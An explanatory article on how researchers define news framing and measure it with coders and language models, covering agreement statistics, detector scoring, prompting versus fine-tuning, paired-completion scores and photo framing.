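# Detecting media framing and manipulative news with language models, and how the same tools can be misused

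## Framing, slant and manipulation: what is being detected

News framing is the choice of what a report emphasizes and what it leaves in the background. Communication researchers have studied it for decades, mostly by reading articles and sorting them by hand. Computer scientists began to automate the sorting in the 2010s. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it much easier, because a researcher can describe a frame in ordinary words and have a model check thousands of articles for it. People can also misuse this ability to slant news, for example by writing fifty headlines and keeping the one that scores highest for a chosen frame.

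How much either use matters depends on what the labels mean, and the terms are loosely defined. Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014), in *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, called the definition of framing "notoriously slippery". The survey *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) still uses the same phrase.

### Entman's definition

Most of this work starts from the definition in *Framing* (1993) by the American communication scholar Robert Entman, who describes framing as a matter of selection and salience. A writer selects some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular reading. That reading can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example was the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, which treated certain civil wars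 as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned their "atheistic aggression" and recommended American support for the other side.

A pair of headlines makes the four functions easier to see. Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024), in *Decoding News Narratives*, imagine two ways to report one budget cut:

- "Government's heartless cutbacks leave thousands without essential services"
- "Government announces reduction in funding for public services"

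The "heartless cutbacks" headline presents a problem (thousands of people lose services they need), names the government as the cause, and makes a moral judgment with the word "heartless". It doesn't state a remedy, but most readers will infer that the money should be put back. The "reduction in funding" headline names the same actor but reports the decision as an administrative event, without mentioning any harm, moral judgment or remedy. It is still selective, because it mentions the budget and leaves out the people who use the services, which would suit the government.

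Entman did not require a frame to perform all four functions, and he thought omissions could matter as much as what a text includes. He pointed out that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, immediate war or sanctions probably followed by war, and left out negotiation. A program that labels one article at a time is unlikely to detect this kind of frame, because the evidence is an option that the article doesn't mention.

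### Kinds of frame

Psychologists and media researchers use the word "framing" for two different things. Psychologists mean equivalence framing, which restates the same fact in different words. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, describes the best-known experiment, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% took the certain option. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same programmes to another group by the number of deaths, 78% took the gamble.

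Emphasis framing stresses some considerations over others. Druckman's example is a Ku Klux Klan rally, which a speaker can present as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Both considerations are relevant, but they are not two wordings of the same fact. The budget headlines are also emphasis framing, because "reduction in funding" does not include the claim that thousands of people will go without services.

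Some scholars, including Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, would rather drop emphasis framing. They argue that the field's broad notion of framing overlaps with priming, agenda-setting and persuasion, so it is unclear what makes framing distinct. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) respond in *Computational frame analysis revisited* that strictly equivalent wordings cover too little of what journalists do when they write about an issue. Most research on automatic detection also favors emphasis framing, and the survey *Connecting the Dots in News Analysis* (2023) adopts it outright. This makes framing harder to verify. A researcher can check that equivalent wordings differ only in presentation, but two emphasis frames carry different information, so there is no neutral original to compare them with.

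Frames can also be generic, applying to any issue, or specific to one debate. The most widely used generic set is the Policy Frames Codebook of Boydstun and colleagues, which has an "other" category and fourteen dimensions, namely economic; capacity and resources; morality; fairness and equality; constitutionality; policy prescription; law and order; security and defence; health and safety; quality of life; cultural identity; public opinion; political; and external regulation and reputation. Issue-specific frames fall within these dimensions. In the death penalty debate, for instance, the argument that the state may execute innocent people falls under fairness and equality.

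*The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) applies this scheme to several thousand articles from 13 American newspapers, mostly from 1990 to 2012, on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. Coders marked every dimension they found in an article, highlighted the passages that signalled each one, and then chose one primary frame for the whole article. Later versions added gun control, the death penalty and climate.

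The other standard dataset is the Gun Violence Frame Corpus, from *Detecting Frames in News Headlines* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2019). It contains only headlines, from 21 American outlets, and uses nine frames. The four generic frames are politics, public opinion, society and culture, and economic consequences. The five specific ones are gun rights, gun control, mental health, safety in schools and public spaces, and race and ethnicity. A headline can have two frames. For example, "It's Time to Hand the Mic to Gun Owners" is labeled with both public opinion and gun rights.

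Generic labels allow comparison across issues but lose detail. Critics of the Policy Frames Codebook, including Mohammad Ali and Naeemul Hassan, object that its broad categories conflate topics with frames. The objection is fair, since an article about a budget is likely to be labelled "economic" whatever its angle. The categories also reflect where they were developed. When coders applied them to 300 Brazilian news articles for *Generalizability of Media Frames* (Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues, 2025), they never chose cultural identity as a primary frame and used six other frames fewer than twenty times each.

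### Slant, falsehood and manipulation

Slant is a consistent lean towards one side, so showing it requires a direction and more than one text. A frame label alone provides neither. In immigration coverage, for example, Boydstun and colleagues use the morality dimension both for the argument that the country should open its doors to those in need and for the argument that immigrants weaken its moral fibre. They therefore code tone separately, by asking whether an article would please or upset advocates for immigrants. Daffara and colleagues cite a study of migration coverage in which the cultural identity frame as a whole leaned only slightly liberal. When the researchers split it into immigrants as a source of diversity and immigrants as a threat to national cohesion, the two halves separated clearly by ideology.

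Not all slant is framing. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) lists categories of media bias separately from categories of framing, and the bias categories include the stories an outlet chooses not to run and the number of words it gives each side. An outlet could lean heavily through its selection of stories alone, even if every article it published looked balanced.

Falsehood is a separate property. Both budget headlines could be true, and both descriptions of the disease programmes were true. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) notes that emphasis can distort an issue without any biased wording. An invented report of a funding cut, written in the neutral style of a news agency, would get the same frame label as a real one, because the label depends on the wording, which does not show whether the cut happened.

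"Manipulation" is the hardest of these terms to define, and researchers disagree about it. Druckman collects three tests from political scientists. A politician or news outlet manipulates people if its influence leaves them with preferences based on incorrect or biased information, leaves them with preferences they would not hold if they had the best available information, or leads them to act against their own interests. All three tests require a counterfactual. To call the "heartless cutbacks" headline manipulative by these tests, a critic would have to look beyond the headline to learn whether thousands of people really lose services, what readers would think after a full account, or what is good for them.

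Other researchers define manipulation much more broadly. Liu and colleagues call framing "a subtle form of media manipulation". *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which concerns chatbots' answers to political questions, classifies uneven emphasis as manipulation, along with the choice between individual anecdotes and systemic analysis. Entman's position makes blame harder to assign. He held that communicators make framing judgements consciously or unconsciously, and that reporters who follow every rule of objectivity can still pass on the frame of whichever source is best at imposing one. Druckman reviewed the experiments and concluded that citizens mostly use frames competently.

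Entman's usage of "framing" is safer for interpreting a detector's output. If every report selects what to include, then every report has a frame, and identifying that frame does not imply wrongdoing. Calling a report manipulative does, and it requires evidence about deception, intent or harm that a label on a text cannot provide. Labels for persuasion techniques, such as loaded language or appeal to fear, are closer to an accusation than frame labels are, and researchers have built separate corpora for them.

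Some detection studies classify text as either framed or not framed, a distinction that Entman's definition does not really allow. Pastorino and colleagues count a headline as framed when it plays up some aspects and plays down others to steer readers, and as not framed otherwise. Card and colleagues, however, argue that framing is a feature of "even seemingly neutral or objective language". The mismatch also shows in the counts. Liu and colleagues report 1,300 headlines relevant to gun violence, all with a frame. Pastorino and colleagues, who reused the corpus to classify headlines as framed or not, count 2,616 relevant headlines, about half with no frame. In that second count, "not framed" can only mean that none of nine gun-related frames applied, so a headline could still frame its subject in some other way.

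### How coders make the labels

Researchers score every automatic detector against labels that people produced. To produce the labels, they usually write a codebook with definitions and examples, train coders on it, have them label the same texts independently, and measure how often the coders agree. If they agree often enough, each coder then labels further texts alone.

Liu and colleagues trained two graduate students to label the gun violence headlines. The students did not reach the required agreement on a first trial of 100 headlines. After more training they reached it on a second 100, and one student then labelled the remaining 2,790 alone. Card and colleagues had more difficulty, with 19 undergraduates, high turnover and guidelines that changed during the work. From their second stage on, at least two people read nearly every article, and weekly meetings covered the pairs of frames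 that coders kept confusing.

Some disagreement between annotators comes from carelessness, but much of it has other causes. In *Framing the News* (2023), two coders picked the main frame of 50 headlines from a short generic list and reached an agreement of only 0.58. When they discussed the mismatches, they found that in some cases both had a good argument. Their backgrounds also affected their choices. One Brazilian article was about an adjustment to *bolsas*, which can mean scholarships or, in another setting, the stock exchange. The Brazilian coder knew that access to scholarships was a live political issue and chose policy prescription, while her Portuguese colleague thought of the stock exchange and chose economic. Card and colleagues argue that much of the variation between annotators reflects valid differences in interpretation, and they deliberately keep the conflicting labels in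 their data.

### What agreement statistics measure

Raw agreement flatters coders when a frame is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 headlines and each marks 20 as framed. They agree on 12 framed headlines and on 72 unframed ones, so they match 84% of the time. But two people who each marked 20 headlines at random would match often as well. Both would mark a given headline 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would pass over it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), which makes 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

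kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha measures nearly the same thing and is also 0.50 here. Card and colleagues explain that alpha calculates chance agreement from all coders' pooled labels, while kappa uses each coder's own label frequencies. Alpha can also be used with more than two coders and when some labels are missing.

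Correcting for chance can greatly lower measured agreement between coders. In *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* (2023), four coders answered 13 questions per article about whether it showed features such as conflict or human interest. Pairs of coders gave the same answer 78% of the time, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52.

Corrected agreement figures don't all use the same correction, however. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), on the war in Ukraine, reports 0.71 from a raw agreement of 85.7%. It uses PABAK, a variant of kappa that sets chance agreement for yes-or-no labels at 50%, however rare the frame is. Most of the agreement in that corpus was that a frame was absent. On the 100 imaginary headlines, PABAK would give 0.68 where kappa gives 0.50, so the corpus's 0.71 indicates weaker agreement than a kappa of 0.71 would.

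Researchers set different thresholds for acceptable agreement between coders. Kunjar and colleagues treat a kappa above 0.6 as reasonably reliable, while Liu and colleagues wanted an alpha of 0.70 or raw agreement above 90%. Published scores fall both above and below these thresholds. Some of the lowest come from studies that label individual sentences, such as *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026), whose coders looked for eight time-related frames in English and German articles.

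| Texts | What coders decided | Agreement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun violence headlines | Main frame; second frame | alpha 0.90; 0.82 | Liu and colleagues |
| US mpox coverage, 100 articles | Presence of seven specific frames | kappa 0.84 | Kunjar and colleagues |
| Brazilian news, 300 articles | Primary frame, 15 options | alpha 0.78 | Daffara and colleagues |
| Media Frames Corpus | Primary frame, 15 options | alpha never above 0.70 | Daffara and colleagues |
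| English and German news | Eight time-related frames, by sentence | alpha 0.49; 0.59 | *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* |
| Media Frames Corpus | Exact passages that cue a frame | alpha 0.08 to 0.23 | Card and colleagues |

The high figures come from studies with short texts, a single issue, or the same two coders, who trained together and discussed their disagreements. Daffara and colleagues attribute their 0.78 partly to using a stable pair of coders, and partly to the coders' habit of choosing broad frames or "other" when nothing fitted. The very low figures for passages should also be discounted somewhat, since the codebook gave little guidance on where a highlighted passage should begin or end.

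### Scoring a detector

In another example, 20 of 100 headlines are framed according to the gold labels, the human labels used as the answer key. A detector flags 25 headlines, 15 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 15 of 25, or 0.60.
- Recall is the share of framed headlines that the detector found: 15 of 20, or 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.
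- Accuracy is the share of all headlines with the right answer: 15 framed plus 70 unframed, or 85%.

The 85% accuracy is the least informative figure, though it sounds the best. A program that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate on the same headlines, with a recall of zero.

The detector also flagged 10 of the 80 unframed headlines, a false positive rate of 12.5%. With the same error rates, precision falls when framed headlines are rarer. If only 40 of 1,000 headlines were framed, the detector would find 30 of them and wrongly flag 120 others, so its precision would drop from 0.60 to 0.20.

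Evaluating a detector on several frames also requires choosing between micro-F1 and macro-F1. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all frames, so common frames dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each frame, so in the gun violence corpus the 38 gun rights headlines count for as much as the 373 about politics. A detector that does well on politics but very poorly on gun rights will score much higher on micro-F1 than on macro-F1.

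We can score a human the same way by treating one coder's labels in the kappa example as gold and the other coder as the detector. The second coder flagged 20 headlines and matched the first on 12, which gives a precision, recall and F1 of 0.60. So a trained person using the same codebook scores below the imaginary detector's 0.67. A model that beats the human score may have learned one coder's habits more closely than a colleague could, without necessarily being better at recognising frames. This is easy to do when the model trains on that coder's labels. It can happen with real data, because one student produced most of the gun violence labels, and the first author's labels served as gold in the mpox study.

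Agreement between coders therefore sets a rough limit on how well a model can score. A model can exceed it, but the excess is hard to interpret. Errors in the gold labels lower the limit further. Pastorino and colleagues reviewed 1,300 of the gun violence headlines and judged 134 of them contested, including "Shopify bans sale of certain firearms, accessories", which the corpus marks as framed. If the labels on those 134 were no better than coin tosses, a perfect classifier would lose about five points of accuracy on the sample.

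## How a language model labels a news text

One article in the immigration part of the Media Frames Corpus is about a GPS device designed to help undocumented migrants cross safely from Mexico into the United States. The writer disapproves and asks whether the device's makers are encouraging people to break the law. A reader could call this a story about legality, security or morality. Before a language model can label this article and thousands of others, a researcher has to decide what counts as one text, which labels are available, what form the answer should take and how to check it.

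### Setting up the task

The researcher first decides whether to label headlines, sentences or whole articles. Headlines are the easiest to code, but the headline of the GPS article amounts to "It's not okay to let the people cross the border", which doesn't mention the device. Sentence labels show where a frame occurs but are less reliable. A whole article usually contains several frames, so the researcher must also decide whether to ask for the main frame or every frame.

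The next step is to remove articles that mention the issue only in passing. When Kunjar and colleagues collected 3,314 American articles containing the word "mpox" or "monkeypox", about a third were mainly about something else. This step doesn't need a powerful model, because an article that uses the word "monkeypox" five times is probably about monkeypox. A program that only counts words, trained on 300 hand-labelled articles, reached a kappa of 0.90 with the human labels, compared with 0.88 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

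The next step is to write a codebook. Kunjar and colleagues gave each frame a definition and a "when not to use" clause that warns coders about common false matches. Another option is to break each frame into yes-or-no questions. The climate news task in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses questions such as whether the story suggests a solution or puts a human face on the problem, and its instructions require a "no" whenever the frame is not explicit. Kunjar and colleagues also tried splitting frames this way but saw no overall improvement in the labels.

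The model's answer must have a fixed form, such as one frame name or a yes or no for each frame, so that another program can process it. Many researchers also ask the model for evidence. *Humans and machines in the loop* (Choucair, Vodden and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of Australian climate coverage in which researchers prompted the model to copy out supporting passages and to give no answer when uncertain, then checked that each frame occurred in the article.

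Finally, the researcher scores the model against gold labels for a sample of articles kept out of the design work. A researcher who keeps rewriting a prompt until its score on 100 articles goes up has fitted the prompt to those articles, and needs new ones to find out how well the prompt works.

### Training a small encoder

An encoder is a model that turns text into numbers and doesn't write anything. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Google trained it on a large amount of unlabelled text, so it represents each word in the context of the words around it. An encoder can tell "we are supportive of AI in education" from "we are not supportive of AI in education", which a word-counting program treats as nearly identical.

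To make a frame detector, the researcher adds a final layer that outputs a probability for each frame and runs labelled articles through the model. When the probabilities differ from the human labels, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly. Kunjar and colleagues used 240 labelled articles to adjust the weights and 160 to monitor the training, then tested the result on 100 others.

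The encoder never processes the codebook. If the GPS article were in the training set with the label "legality", the model could pick up on its wording, but the training data wouldn't include the coders' reasons for choosing legality over morality. The model has to infer each frame from examples, and rare frames have few examples.

### Prompting a general model

A general model such as Llama or Claude can label an article from a prompt that contains the task, the codebook's definitions, the article and the required answer format. This is called zero-shot prompting. In few-shot prompting, the researcher also includes a handful of labelled examples. Neither method changes the model's weights, so a researcher moving from immigration to gun control rewrites a page of instructions instead of labelling several hundred more articles, although accuracy may not carry over to the new topic.

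Kunjar and colleagues ran both methods on the same 100 mpox articles, with seven frames. The kappas below are averages over the frames. The human rows show agreement between the two coders, and the other rows show agreement between a model and the gold labels.

| Method | Labelled articles used to build it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (Naïve Bayes) | 400 | 0.28 |
| BERT | 400 | 0.41 |
| DeBERTa, a later encoder | 400 | 0.45 |
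| Llama 3.1-8B, prompted | 0 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 400 | 0.48 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 0 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 0 | 0.63 |
| Human coders, first round | – | 0.57 |
| Human coders, after discussion | – | 0.84 |

Prompting looks better on average here, but the results differ between common and rare frames. On the most common frame, sexual stigma and transmission, which appeared in 38% of the test articles, DeBERTa scored 0.61 and Claude 0.47. On racial disparities, which appeared in 12%, Claude scored 0.95 and DeBERTa 0.45. BERT scored zero on global relations, which appeared in 10%. If that frame was as rare in the training articles, BERT had only about two dozen examples to learn from.

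As a rule of thumb, Kunjar and colleagues suggest training an encoder for frames that occur in more than 30% of articles and prompting a general model for rarer ones. They also suggest having two people label 50 to 100 articles first, and treating the task as hard if the coders' agreement (kappa) is below 0.6 before any discussion. The 30% threshold comes from seven frames in the coverage of one epidemic, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so it may well have changed.

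Fine-tuning Llama on the 400 labelled articles barely helped. Kunjar and colleagues suggest that general models need far more examples than encoders to benefit from training. Both open models also flagged too many frames, possibly because they have a general bias towards answering "yes" or because they didn't follow a long codebook closely.

Researchers can also use a small encoder without labelling any examples. *Towards algorithmic framing analysis* (2025) tested BERT-NLI, a version of BERT trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, which can therefore judge whether a description of a frame follows from a news text. Its agreement with human coders varied widely between datasets.

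### Reasoning in fixed steps

If a prompted model outputs only a label such as "legality", a researcher can't see what in the text led to it. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) had Llama3-8B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, write out an argument before its answer. They used immigration texts of about 250 words from the Media Frames Corpus and dropped the "other" category, which left 14 frames.

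The researchers' prompt gives the model the article and the frame definitions, then asks for a summary of one or two sentences. Next, the model has to name at least two frames that could apply, argue for the best one using keywords from the definitions, and briefly explain why the others fit less well. It must end with a line containing only the name of the chosen frame. The researchers had also tried just telling the model to think step by step, but its answers were rambling and often reached no conclusion.

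For the GPS article, the model proposed two labels, legality and security. It chose legality, citing phrases such as "unlawful activity" and "civil disobedience", and treated the device's encryption as a less important point about security.

The researchers compared this with plain prompting on two samples of 700 texts, one with 50 texts for each frame and one with the corpus's natural mix, in which political and legal stories dominate.

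| Prompt | Equal numbers per frame: agreement, F1 | Natural mix: agreement, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 28%, 0.19 | 40%, 0.20 |
| Five examples | 28%, 0.24 | 41%, 0.27 |
| Fixed reasoning steps | 36%, 0.28 | 42%, 0.29 |

Random guessing would match 7% of the labels in the equal sample. Always answering "political" would match about 16% in the natural mix, based on the counts Alonso del Barrio and colleagues give for the whole immigration set. The scores are low in absolute terms, though the fixed steps clearly helped on the equal sample. On the natural mix, which is more like a newspaper archive, agreement rose by one or two points, a gain small enough to be chance.

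Some of the errors are debatable. The model labelled 17 of the 50 policy texts as political, but a story about an immigration bill is often about both policy and politics. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues looked into this with ten annotators, mostly graduate students. Each annotator chose a frame for ten texts, locked in the choice, and then saw the model's argument. The researchers had picked five texts where the model matched the corpus label and five where it didn't.

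Of the annotators' 100 choices, 32 matched the corpus label and 36 matched the model's label. On the GPS article, five of the ten annotators chose legality, as the model did, and only one chose the corpus label. The model's answer still counted as wrong.

The annotators mostly found the model's arguments sensible. The paper reports a mean rating of 4.1 out of 5, although the ratings it lists for the ten texts average 3.9 and range from 2.7 to 4.5. An argument can seem sensible and change people's minds even when it is wrong. On one text where the model had missed the corpus label, the study asked the six annotators who had chosen a different frame from the model whether they would change their answer after reading its argument. Their responses averaged 3.7 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". When a model drafts labels for a person to approve, it is therefore safer to collect the person's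 own label before they read the model's argument, as this study did, because a label given afterwards is not an independent check.

### Scores instead of categories

A category doesn't show how strongly an article leans towards a frame. Angus and O'Neill (2024), in *Paired Completion*, propose a score that measures this without asking the model a question. They place the text after a sentence typical of one side of a debate and record the probability that the model assigns to each word of the text. Then they do the same with a sentence typical of the other side.

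Call the two opening sentences s₁ and s₂ and the text x, and write lp(x | s) for the logarithm of the probability of x coming after s. The score is

Δ = lp(x | s₁) − lp(x | s₂)

Suppose s₁ is "Owning a dog will improve your life", s₂ is "Owning a dog will ruin your life", and the text is "Pets keep you fit". With invented probabilities for the four words, the calculation goes like this:

| Opening sentence | Pets | keep | you | fit | Product |
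|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… improve your life" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.0002 |
| "… ruin your life" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.00002 |

The natural logarithms of the products are −8.52 and −10.82, so Δ = −8.52 − (−10.82) = 2.30. A positive score means the text fits better with s₁. Here the text is about ten times as probable after the "improve" sentence as after the "ruin" sentence, because e^2.30 ≈ 10.

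A text full of unusual words has a low probability whatever comes before it. Taking the difference cancels out this effect because it is the same on both sides. The method also avoids a problem with similarity measures, which would rate the two opening sentences as similar because they share almost all their words, even though they express opposite views.

Δ is a sum over words, so a long text can score higher than a short one with the same lean. Comparing the two fairly requires some correction for length.

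Angus and O'Neill tested paired completion mainly on sentences that a language model had written to represent two sides of an issue. With two opening sentences per side, the open model Mixtral reached an F1 of 0.90, and labelling the test texts cost $0.28. GPT-4 Turbo with an ordinary prompt reached 0.93 for $2.60. GPT-3.5 with an ordinary prompt reached 0.88 for $0.09, which weakens Angus and O'Neill's claim that paired completion is cost-effective. A better argument for the method is that its strongest versions favoured one side over the other less than the strongest prompts did.

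The method did worse on real texts. When the researchers tested every pair of 11 frames on immigration tweets, F1 ranged from 0.87 down to 0.09. The worst pair was immigrants as victims of global poverty and immigrants as victims of hardship in general, which many people would also struggle to tell apart. The method needs two positions that really differ, and it only measures which of them a text is closer to, so even a text about something else would get a score.

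Because Δ is a number, a user can rank texts by it as well as classify them, and could use the same ranking to choose the most slanted of several drafts.

### Finding frames without a list

All of this assumes that a list of frames already exists. When the issue is new, as mpox was for American newspapers in 2022, researchers usually read a sample of articles and build the list themselves. A model can draft one instead. Kunjar and colleagues had a model write short notes on 100 articles, group the notes into themes and turn the themes into defined frames. The model produced 11 frames, while two human coders had produced seven. Five of the seven human frames had a good counterpart in the model's list.

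Some frames had similar names but different meanings. The model's "Global health cooperation" frame covered obstacles to getting care across the world, while the coders' "Global relations" frame covered the whole argument over whether countries should cooperate or look after themselves. When the researchers had one model label articles with each codebook, the labels differed. Anyone who replaces a human codebook with one drafted by a model may therefore change the results without noticing.

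The Australian study that Choucair and colleagues describe found a similar overlap. Five people and Meta's Llama-3 each analysed 12 articles about climate protest groups. The people found 13 frames and the model found 12, with nine in common. The model's frames were broader and less tied to the issue. With only 12 articles, the result is suggestive at most. The human frames also varied a lot in style and depth between coders, so they were not a firm standard for judging the model's frames.

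The sociological study *Large Language Models and Social Movement Framing* combines both approaches. It drafted frames from coverage of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, fixed them in a codebook, checked that human coders agreed when applying it, compared three models against the human labels, and then ran the best model on all 11,275 articles. This order keeps exploration separate from measurement.

### Reading the photograph with the text

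An article about immigration may discuss wages and crime under a photograph of protesters facing police. A label based on the text alone would leave out what the photograph emphasizes. *Detecting Frames in News Headlines and Lead Images in U.S. Gun Violence* (2024) analyzed headlines and photographs together for one issue. Arora, Yadav and colleagues (2025) did the same for about 500,000 American articles on all subjects in *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News*.

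In one study, researchers used Mistral-7B to label an article's text and Pixtral-12B, a model that accepts images, to label its picture. Each model could choose as many of the 15 generic frames as applied. The researchers then adjusted the prompts after looking at the mistakes. For example, Pixtral tended to assign an economic frame whenever somebody in a photograph wore business clothes, so they told it not to rely on clothing.

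On articles from the Media Frames Corpus, the text model named at least one of the human labels 95.7% of the time. This is an easy test, because each article had up to three human labels. A program that picked four of the 15 frames at random would match at least one of three labels about 64% of the time. On stricter measures, the model had a precision of 0.42, a recall of 0.62 and a micro-F1 of 0.50.

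Photographs are harder for both people and models to judge. When two of the researchers labelled 600 images, their agreement was only 0.39 (alpha). They therefore counted the model's label as correct if either of them had chosen it. By this lenient measure, the model gave at least one correct label for 84% of the images.

Across the articles that remained after filtering, the model found an average of 3.6 frames per text and 1.3 per picture, and an article's text and picture often had different frames. In war coverage, the texts leaned towards foreign relations and crime, while the photographs more often showed speeches, which count as public opinion, and military equipment, which counts as capacity and resources. A codebook written for text can fit pictures poorly. A photograph of a tank, for example, may get the "capacity and resources" label just because a tank is something a camera can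 show. Some of the gap between text and picture probably reflects what photographs can depict rather than what editors chose to emphasize.

### What each route costs

Training an encoder takes the most labelled data, a few hundred articles for each new issue, plus a test set. Prompting, with or without step-by-step reasoning, takes only a test set and some extra labelled articles for improving the prompt. Paired completion takes five to ten example sentences for each side, which a model can write, but a researcher still has to label a test set to trust the scores.

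A large language model costs more to run than a simpler classifier. Angus and O'Neill also tested a simple classifier trained on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. With 500 labelled texts, it matched GPT-4 Turbo's F1 of 0.93 and processed the test texts for a fifth of a cent instead of $2.60. With ten labelled texts, its F1 fell to 0.75. The price of a hosted model is small next to coders' wages for a few thousand articles, but it becomes significant for millions.

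Reasoning in steps takes more computing, since the model writes several paragraphs instead of one word. It also adds reading time if anyone uses the justifications. The annotators in the migration study needed about 90 minutes for ten texts, including the introduction and their own written comments. At that pace, one person would need more than 100 hours to go through a sample of 700.

Reproducibility depends mostly on who holds the model. A researcher can archive a fine-tuned encoder or an open model such as Llama, and someone else can run it years later with the same settings. Researchers can't count on this with a hosted model. For example, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models provided the word probabilities that paired completion needs, but OpenAI later switched the feature off, so nobody could repeat a study that had relied on it. Running a model locally also keeps the articles off a company's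 servers, which matters when the publisher hasn't agreed to share them.

Even on an archived model, small changes in the prompt's wording or the settings can shift the labels so much that, as Kunjar and colleagues warn, a researcher could easily steer them towards a preferred result. Publishing the prompt lets others test how much the findings depend on it, and choosing it before seeing the results removes most of the temptation to steer the labels.

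## Accuracy of frame detection on familiar and unfamiliar topics

Pastorino and colleagues measured how much rewording a prompt can change a model's labels. They asked several models whether each of 2,594 headlines from the Gun Violence Frame Corpus was framed. By their count, 1,293 were framed and 1,301 were not. The strongest model they tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Gun-violence headlines

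Some prompts gave a definition of framing, some gave two or eight labelled examples, and some told the model to explain its answer. GPT-4 did best when the prompt asked for an explanation and gave eight examples about gun violence that illustrated several frames. It reached an F1 of 0.70 and an accuracy of 67%. The best F1 was 0.66 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.62 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

An F1 of 0.70 is only slightly better than the 0.67 a program would get by flagging every headline as framed. Half of these headlines are framed, so that program would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.50. Accuracy is more informative here, because the same program would get only 50%.

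Rewording affected GPT-4's results when the model had neither a definition nor examples. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores and the number of headlines in each class.

| Prompt | F1 | Accuracy | Share of all headlines flagged | Share of "not framed" headlines flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.65 | 58% | 69% | 60% |
| Different wording | 0.47 | 61% | 25% | 15% |

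Accuracy rose slightly even though the score fell from 0.65 to 0.47. With the new wording, GPT-4 labelled far fewer headlines as framed, so it missed more framed headlines but raised fewer false alarms. For a researcher estimating how much gun coverage is framed, this is worse than a simple loss of accuracy. The estimate falls from 69% to 25% with the new wording, while the corpus labels give 50%.

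Adding a definition to the prompt reduced the effect of rewording, but GPT-4's F1 still fell from 0.65 to 0.57 when the researchers reworded that prompt. Pastorino and colleagues also conclude that asking for explanations makes the results more stable. This was true of GPT-3.5 across the main prompts, where its F1 ranged from 0.20 to 0.57 without explanations and from 0.59 to 0.66 with them. But GPT-4's F1 with explanations fell from 0.64 to 0.46 when the prompt was reworded.

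Fine-tuning worked better on this corpus. After the researchers trained the large version of FLAN-T5, a Google model with 783 million parameters, on part of the corpus, it labelled 79% of the held-out headlines correctly. Without this training, its accuracy was below 50% under every prompt.

### Headlines on mixed topics

To test models on unfamiliar topics, Pastorino and colleagues collected 157 headlines about subjects such as weather, public health, migration and European affairs. GPT-4 was 80% accurate, while the fine-tuned FLAN-T5 fell to 69%, behind Llama 3 (73%) and GPT-3.5 (71%). The researchers take this as evidence that general models adapt to new topics better than fine-tuned ones.

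According to counts calculated from the published scores, GPT-4 found 73 of the 83 framed headlines and FLAN-T5 found 55. Each model wrongly flagged 21 of the 74 unframed headlines, so GPT-4 did better only because it found more of the framed ones.

It is unsurprising that FLAN-T5 missed them, because "framed" means something different in the two sets. In the gun corpus it means that one of nine gun-related frames applies. In the mixed set it means that, in one expert's judgement, the headline plays up some aspects of an event to steer readers. FLAN-T5 had learned only the gun corpus's definition. A slanted headline about the weather has no gun-related frame, so a model could apply that definition perfectly and still get the headline wrong. Both the topic and the definition changed between the two sets, so the test can't show how much each contributed to the drop from 79% to 69%.

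GPT-4's higher score has a similar problem. The framed headlines came from a website that collects examples of news framing and presumably picks striking ones, while the unframed headlines came from the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mail*. Conspicuous framing is easier to spot, so GPT-4 could score 80% here and 67% on gun violence without being any better at unfamiliar topics. The 80% is also the best result from four prompts tried on the same 157 headlines, and the other three gave 72%, 73% and 78%. With so few headlines, the margin of error is about six points either way.

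The mixed set shows that GPT-4 can recognise clear cases of framing on many subjects without training on them. To show that it transfers to new topics better than a fine-tuned model, a test would have to keep the labelling rule fixed and change only the topic.

### Emotional wording and contested labels

GPT-4 often flagged headlines as framed when they were only sad. One was "This list of lives lost in mass shootings grows longer. Here are their names." Its corpus label is "not framed", and GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 agreed. GPT-4 called it framed because it focuses on the tragic side of the shootings and evokes empathy. GPT-4 also flagged a headline that described a celebrity as "devastated" by her niece's death. Pastorino and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 confuses emotional language with framing, but they don't count how many of its false alarms have this cause. Even with its best prompt, GPT-4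 flagged about 45% of the headlines labelled "not framed".

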